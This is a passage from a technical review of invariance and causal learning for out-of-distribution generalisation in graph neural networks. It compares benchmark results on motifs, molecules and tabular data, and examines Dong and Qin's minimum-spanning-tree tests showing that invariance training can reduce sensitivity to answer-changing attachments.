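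Xu and colleagues attribute this to trying to separate the causal part of a graph from the rest in a single step. Their method, GPro, removes the edges that look least causal over several rounds, for example 10% at a time, and they report that it beats the next-best method by 4.91% on average. Researchers can build this kind of oracle only when they already know the causal part, which usually means using synthetic graphs.

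### Newer results on motifs and molecules

Two comparisons from 2025 show the same difference between synthetic graphs and molecules. *Raising the Bar in Graph OOD Generalization* (Shen, Miao and colleagues, 2025) introduced MPHIL, and Qiu and colleagues tested IDG, which selects subgraphs whose representations have a large norm. The table shows accuracy for the motifs and coloured digits and ROC-AUC for the molecules. IC50 is another measure of a molecule's effect. The coloured digits here are a multi-class version of the dataset.

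| Dataset | Ordinary training (Shen) | GALA (Shen) | MPHIL (Shen) | Ordinary training (Qiu) | IDG (Qiu) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GOOD-Motif, new bases | 60.9 | 73.0 | 76.2 | 63.8 | 82.5 |
| Coloured digits | 26.6 | 40.6 | 41.3 | 27.8 | 55.3 |
| GOOD-HIV, new scaffolds | 69.6 | 71.2 | 74.7 | 69.6 | 73.2 |
| EC50, new assays | 65.3 | 77.2 | 78.1 | 67.4 | 80.5 |
| EC50, new scaffolds | 65.0 | 67.0 | 68.9 | 65.0 | 68.3 |
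| IC50, new scaffolds | 67.5 | 66.4 | 68.6 | 68.8 | 70.0 |

MPHIL and IDG gain 15 to 28 points on the motifs and coloured digits, but only 1 to 5 when the test molecules have new scaffolds. On GOOD-HIV, they gain about 8 points when the test molecules differ in size instead.

On GOOD-HIV with new scaffolds, seven of the 16 methods that Shen and colleagues tested scored lower than ordinary training: VREx, CIGA, DIR, CAL, GIL, DisC and MoleOOD, which was designed for molecules. DisC scored almost 11 points lower, but the others were within about 1 point, which is less than the variation between ordinary training runs. Several scores in the two papers, including the one for ordinary training on GOOD-HIV, are identical to the second decimal place, so the results aren't fully independent.

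The large gains on EC50 with new assays may come largely from a weak baseline. GALA scored 77.6 in Chen and colleagues' experiments and 77.2 in Shen and colleagues', but ordinary training scored 76.4 in the first and 65.3 in the second. GALA's gain is therefore about 1 point or about 12, depending on which baseline we use. GALA scored below ordinary training on three of the six drug-affinity datasets in Shen and colleagues' comparison, though on one of them by only 0.03 points.

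It is also unclear whether MPHIL's gains come from invariance. MPHIL represents each class by several typical points on a sphere, called prototypes, and assigns a graph to the class of the prototype it matches best. Training pulls graphs towards the prototypes of their own class and pushes the prototypes of different classes apart. It uses only pooled graphs and their labels, so by the impossibility result for such data, it can't distinguish an invariant pattern from an equally predictive spurious one. Keeping the classes apart may help for other reasons, as E2A improved accuracy without an invariance penalty.

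A model can score high without finding the whole causal part. Qiu and colleagues checked which edges IDG selected on GOOD-Motif, where they knew the true motifs. With new bases, the selected subgraphs contained only 44% of the motifs' edges, although IDG's accuracy was 82.5%. With new graph sizes, they contained 30%, and accuracy was 73.2%. A network may be able to recognise a motif from some of its edges, or it may still be using other parts of the graph.

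### Leaked and unbalanced data

The oracle's advantage from seeing related molecules is similar to data leakage, in which training examples are near copies of test examples. Suppose 40% of the test molecules have near copies in the training data, and a model correctly predicts 95% of these and 65% of the rest. Its overall accuracy is 77%, but it would be about 65% on a collection of new molecules. Removing the copies from the training data would make the test a more accurate measure of how well the model handles new molecules, though it wouldn't improve the model.

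In 2025, David Graber and colleagues found this problem in PDBbind, a collection of proteins bound to small molecules with measured binding strengths. Many complexes in the standard test set closely resembled complexes in the training data. Their cleaned version, PDBbind CleanSplit, removes the near copies from training. Leading models scored substantially lower after retraining on it, while the group's own graph neural network kept a high score. The drop shows that leakage had inflated the other models' scores, but it doesn't show that a spurious correlation between some chemical part and the label had misled them.

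Correcting an imbalance in the data can raise real accuracy. Yao and colleagues did this by refitting a network's last layer on balanced motif graphs, but the method requires knowing which feature to balance. Neither result compares cleaning with an invariance method on the same molecules, so it is unclear which would help more there.

### When dropping a spurious clue pays

Even a perfect method for finding the invariant part can lower accuracy, because the spurious part may contain useful information. In the coloured digits, the shape agrees with the label 75% of the time in all the data, and the colour agrees 85% of the time in the training data. If their errors are independent, the best rule on the training data is to always follow the colour, which gives 85% accuracy there, compared with 75% for a model that uses only the shape.

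A model that ignores the colour therefore scores 10 points lower if nothing shifts. It scores higher only if the colour's agreement with the label falls below 75%. At 80%, for example, the correlation is weaker, but the model that follows the colour still scores 5 points higher.

The better choice depends on which shifts we expect. Suppose new data either resemble the training data or have the colour's agreement reduced to 10%. The shape-only model is then more accurate on average if the probability of the reduction is above 13%. If the agreement falls only to 70%, that probability must be above 67%. A researcher concerned with the worst case would choose the shape-only model in both situations, because its accuracy never falls below 75%.

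A weaker spurious clue can be worth keeping even after a large shift. Suppose there are two invariant clues that each agree with the label 75% of the time, and one spurious clue that agrees 70% of the time in the training data, all with independent errors. The best rule is a majority vote. The invariant clues are both right 56.25% of the time and disagree 37.5% of the time, so the spurious clue matters only when it breaks a tie. If its agreement with the label is $q$, the accuracy is

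$$0.5625 + 0.375\,q$$

Using the spurious clue to break ties gives the model an accuracy of 82.5% on the training data. Without that clue, it would have to guess when there is a tie, and its accuracy would be 75%. The break-even point is now $q = 0.5$, so the spurious clue helps as long as it remains better than chance. If its correlation with the label reverses and $q$ falls to 0.3, accuracy drops to 67.5%.

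Premise 3 is therefore most plausible when a spurious clue is strong enough to override the invariant ones and its correlation is likely to collapse or reverse. Synthetic benchmarks are often designed to meet both conditions.

### Causal features in ordinary tables

Researchers can test Premise 3 more directly on tables of named variables, because they can judge which variables are causes without extracting them from a graph. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024), Vivian Nastl and Moritz Hardt did this for 16 prediction tasks in areas such as health, employment and education, each with data from several domains. They identified the variables that were plausible causes of the outcome, then trained models on those alone and on all the variables.

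Models that used all the variables were more accurate than the causal models, both in the original domains and in new ones. Their accuracy didn't drop more in the new domains, so the causal models weren't more stable either. Methods designed for causal or invariant learning did no better than standard models that used all the variables. The results held when Nastl and Hardt allowed for mistakes in how they had sorted the variables.

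These results fit the tie-breaking example. If non-causal correlations usually weaken between domains without reversing, they remain useful. But the results don't rule out that causal models would do better after a more severe shift.

Hidden causes offer another explanation. *When Shift Happens* (2025), which cites Nastl and Hardt, attributes problems under distribution shift to confounding. Suppose fit students play basketball with probability 0.6 and other students with probability 0.2, but the data don't record fitness. At one university 50% of students are fit, and at another 80% are. A model that uses only the recorded causes, such as free time, might predict that 40% of students play at each university, but the true figure at the second is 52%. A non-causal variable that correlates with fitness could help the model reduce this error.

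Now suppose that fit students own running shoes, other students don't, and the data record who owns them. Owning the shoes doesn't cause anyone to play basketball, but it indicates fitness, so a model that uses it predicts correctly at both universities. Here the recorded causes have an unstable relation to the label, and adding a non-causal variable makes the relation stable. An invariance method could keep this variable, while a method that uses only causes would discard it. Nastl and Hardt's comparison of variables is therefore stronger evidence against restricting models to causes than against invariant representations in general.

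A study of intensive-care patients found some benefit from both causal and non-causal variables. *Causally-informed Deep Learning towards Explainable and Generalizable Outcomes Prediction in Critical Care* (2025) trained a model called cDEEP on patients aged 75 or under and tested it on older ones. cDEEP uses only causal variables, and the paper proves that this gives the best worst-case performance if shifts come from interventions on the variables. The model was accurate on the older patients, but a fuller version, cDEEP-full, did even better. The paper notes that non-causal variables may contain information the causal ones miss.

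More recent evidence supports using causal structure as a guide instead of a strict filter. *CAFE* (2026) uses an approximate causal diagram to build new features for tabular data. The researchers tested it on Folktables, a collection of US census data, by training on California and testing on Texas or Ohio, and by training on 2014 data and testing on 2018 data. CAFE kept 91.4% to 95.2% of its original performance. Relying on correlations can hurt performance. GRFG, which builds features from correlations, did worse than using the raw data in two of these three tests.

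CAFE's advantage was clearest under artificial shifts, where its performance fell a quarter to a third as much as that of the strongest correlation-based methods. However, the researchers designed these shifts to leave the causal mechanisms unchanged, which favours a causal method. Both the size of a drop in accuracy and the share of performance a model keeps can mislead if the models start from different levels.

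### Invariance training that discards a real cause

The break-even calculations assume that an invariant model keeps all of the invariant part, but training may not achieve this. In CIA, for example, too strong a penalty made the representations collapse, which was easy to notice because accuracy fell. Dong and Qin (2026), in *Evaluating invariance training with certified answer-changing controls in neural graph algorithms*, found a loss of the invariant part that ordinary measures of accuracy and invariance miss.

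Dong and Qin's main task is to find a minimum spanning tree. If the nodes are towns and each edge is labelled with the cost of laying a cable between two of them, the minimum spanning tree is the cheapest set of cables that connects all the towns. The network predicts whether each edge belongs to the tree. When all the costs differ, an edge is left out exactly when it is the most expensive one on some loop. They can therefore prove which changes to a graph affect the correct answer, which is rarely possible with real data.

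They used three kinds of change. Suppose the cables between three towns cost 2 for A–B, 5 for B–C and 7 for A–C. The tree then consists of A–B and B–C.

1. *Attachment through one edge.* Two new towns, D and E, have a cable between them that costs 1. A single new cable, A–D, connects them to the others. This creates no loop, so the labels of the original edges stay the same.
2. *Attachment through two edges.* The new cables are A–D, which costs 0.3, and C–E, which costs 0.6. They create the loop A–D–E–C–B–A. The most expensive cable on it is B–C, which therefore leaves the tree.
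3. *Change of weight.* The cost of A–C falls from 7 to 4. A–C enters the tree and B–C leaves it, with no new towns.

Dong and Qin count a violation if the network changes any prediction for the original edges after an attachment through one edge. For the other two changes, they count a response if the network changes its prediction for at least one edge whose true label changes.

The main model is a graph transformer, in which every node can exchange information directly with every other node, not only with its neighbours. It was trained on graphs with 16 nodes. Dong and Qin took the 64-node test graphs that it had solved perfectly and attached another 64 nodes to each through one edge. This changed at least one prediction in 53.3% to 65.9% of the graphs, depending on the training run. Adding the same nodes without a connecting edge had nearly the same effect, so the problem was the extra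 nodes and not the connection. Size also mattered a great deal, as the rate was below 0.5% when the original graph and the attachment had 16 nodes in total.

Invariance training showed the network each training graph with and without a harmless attachment, and rewarded it for treating the original edges the same way. Dong and Qin tried three versions:

- *Added examples* gives the network the correct labels for the enlarged graph as well, with or without a penalty on changed predictions.
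- *Penalty only* penalises changed predictions without giving the labels for the enlarged graph.
- *Contrastive* makes the representations of each original edge similar in the two graphs.

The table shows results for 16-node graphs with 16-node attachments, averaged over three training runs. The first three columns are percentages of all tested pairs of graphs. F1 measures accuracy on unchanged graphs and has a maximum of 1.

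| Training | Violations | Response to two-edge attachments | Response to changes of weight | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.91 | 97.6 | 99.5 | 0.998 |
| Added examples, no penalty | 0.94 | 76.9 | 99.6 | 0.999 |
| Added examples, strong penalty | 0.56 | 68.9 | 99.5 | 0.999 |
| Penalty only, strong | 0.52 | 66.0 | 99.5 | 0.998 |
| Contrastive, weak | 2.02 | 79.0 | 99.5 | 0.998 |

Invariance training reduced violations from 2.91% to between 0.52% and 2.02% and left accuracy almost unchanged. But the response to two-edge attachments fell from 97.6% to between 66.0% and 79.0%. When a network fails to respond on a graph it had solved perfectly, it keeps the one original edge that should be removed from the tree.

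The invariance-trained networks also lost many responses and gained very few. Each comparison tested an invariance-trained network and an ordinary one on the same 1,000 pairs of graphs. The ordinary network alone responded on 179 to 354 pairs, depending on the comparison, while the invariance-trained network alone responded on only 6 to 16.

A likely explanation is that the networks learned a new spurious correlation. Every attachment in the invariance training was harmless, so a network could satisfy the objective by relying less on attached material in general. It would then miss some attachments that matter. Dong and Qin didn't identify the mechanism inside the network, but the loss appeared with all three versions of the training, so it doesn't depend on one particular penalty.

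### Why the other test missed the loss

The change-of-weight test didn't detect the loss because it attaches nothing, and a network that has learned to ignore attachments can still respond normally to a new weight on an original edge. If Dong and Qin had used only this test, invariance training would have looked like a pure improvement. Among graphs that the network solved perfectly, the share on which it both ignored a harmless attachment and handled the change of weight correctly rose from 97.0% to 98.9%.

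Dong and Qin recommend testing with the same kind of changes used in training, but with ones that alter the answer. Their two tests also differ in other ways, however. The two-edge attachments use connecting edges with unusually low weights, and they kept only attachments that changed a label. The experiment therefore shows that the choice of test can reverse the conclusion, but it doesn't prove that attaching material is the only difference that matters.

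On larger graphs, ordinary accuracy tests were enough to show the harm from invariance training. When Dong and Qin attached 64 nodes to 64-node graphs, the training lowered violations from 76.2% to between 53.8% and 65.4%, but F1 on unchanged graphs also fell, from at least 0.960 to between 0.761 and 0.942. With added examples and a strong penalty, the response to weight changes dropped from 95.3% to 84.0%, and the response to two-edge attachments dropped from 69.7% to 33.9%.

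A message-passing network gained even less from invariance training. On the small graphs, added examples with a weak penalty reduced violations only from 8.30% to 7.29%, and lowered the response to two-edge attachments from 82.5% to 75.1%. A strong penalty lowered that response to 64.4% and reduced accuracy, but hardly reduced violations any further. Without a connecting edge, the network had no violations, because no messages could reach the original graph.

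### Avoiding the trade-off

Dong and Qin then showed that a network can ignore harmless attachments and still respond to the others. Their method, blockwise execution, divides a graph into blocks, which are the largest pieces that stay connected after the removal of any one node. Every loop lies within a single block, so whether an edge belongs to the minimum spanning tree depends only on its own block. The method has four steps:

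1. An algorithm finds the blocks.
2. Each block becomes a separate input, with its own copy of any node that it shares with another block.
3. The trained network scores the edges of each block, without any change to its weights.
4. The method combines the scores into a tree. It always includes an edge that lies on no loop, because the tree would otherwise be disconnected.

Attaching new material to a graph through one edge adds new blocks but doesn't change the old ones, so the network receives the same inputs for the original edges. Attaching it through two edges creates a loop through both old and new material, which puts them in the same block, where the network can take the new material into account.

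With the weights from ordinary training, blockwise execution reduced the transformer's violations from 2.91% to zero. The response to two-edge attachments rose from 97.6% to 98.1%, while accuracy and the response to changes of weight stayed essentially the same. A model can therefore be invariant on this task without losing sensitivity.

Blockwise execution did not undo most of the damage from invariance training. For the network trained with added examples and a strong penalty, the response to two-edge attachments rose only from 68.9% to 73.4%. Training had changed the network's weights so that it responded less even when the relevant material was in the same block.

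Dong and Qin also fell short with a gentler intervention, which tried to stop information from flowing between blocks inside the transformer, mainly by restricting which parts of the graph could attend to each other. On the large graphs, violations fell from 70.5–77.0% to 5.7–7.6%. Information can still pass between two blocks that share a node, through that node's representation. Giving each block its own copy of the node closes this route.

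The evidence that blockwise execution preserves accuracy comes mainly from small graphs. In the 64-node graphs, the largest block contained 99.1% of the nodes on average, so there was almost nothing to divide except the attachment. In the 16-node graphs, the largest block contained 83.5%. Blockwise execution solved about as many of the 16-node graphs perfectly as normal execution did, including those that divided into several sizeable blocks.

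It also worked for finding shortest paths from a starting node, with separately trained networks. An ordinary network changed an answer that should have stayed the same on about 6.5% of the graphs it had solved perfectly. The blockwise network never did, and it responded to between 93.6% and 98.0% of attachments that created a shorter path. Blocks aren't fully independent in this task, so the network must pass on one number, the predicted distance from the start to the node where the next block begins.

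The division into blocks comes from a theorem about spanning trees or shortest paths, not from the training data. There is no similar theorem for identifying which parts of a molecule affect its binding to a protein. Methods such as DIR and CAL train a network to make the same prediction when the supposedly irrelevant parts are swapped. If some scaffolds prevent a functional group from reaching its target, the network could learn to ignore a real cause. To detect this error, researchers would need test molecules that differ only in their scaffold but have different measured labels.
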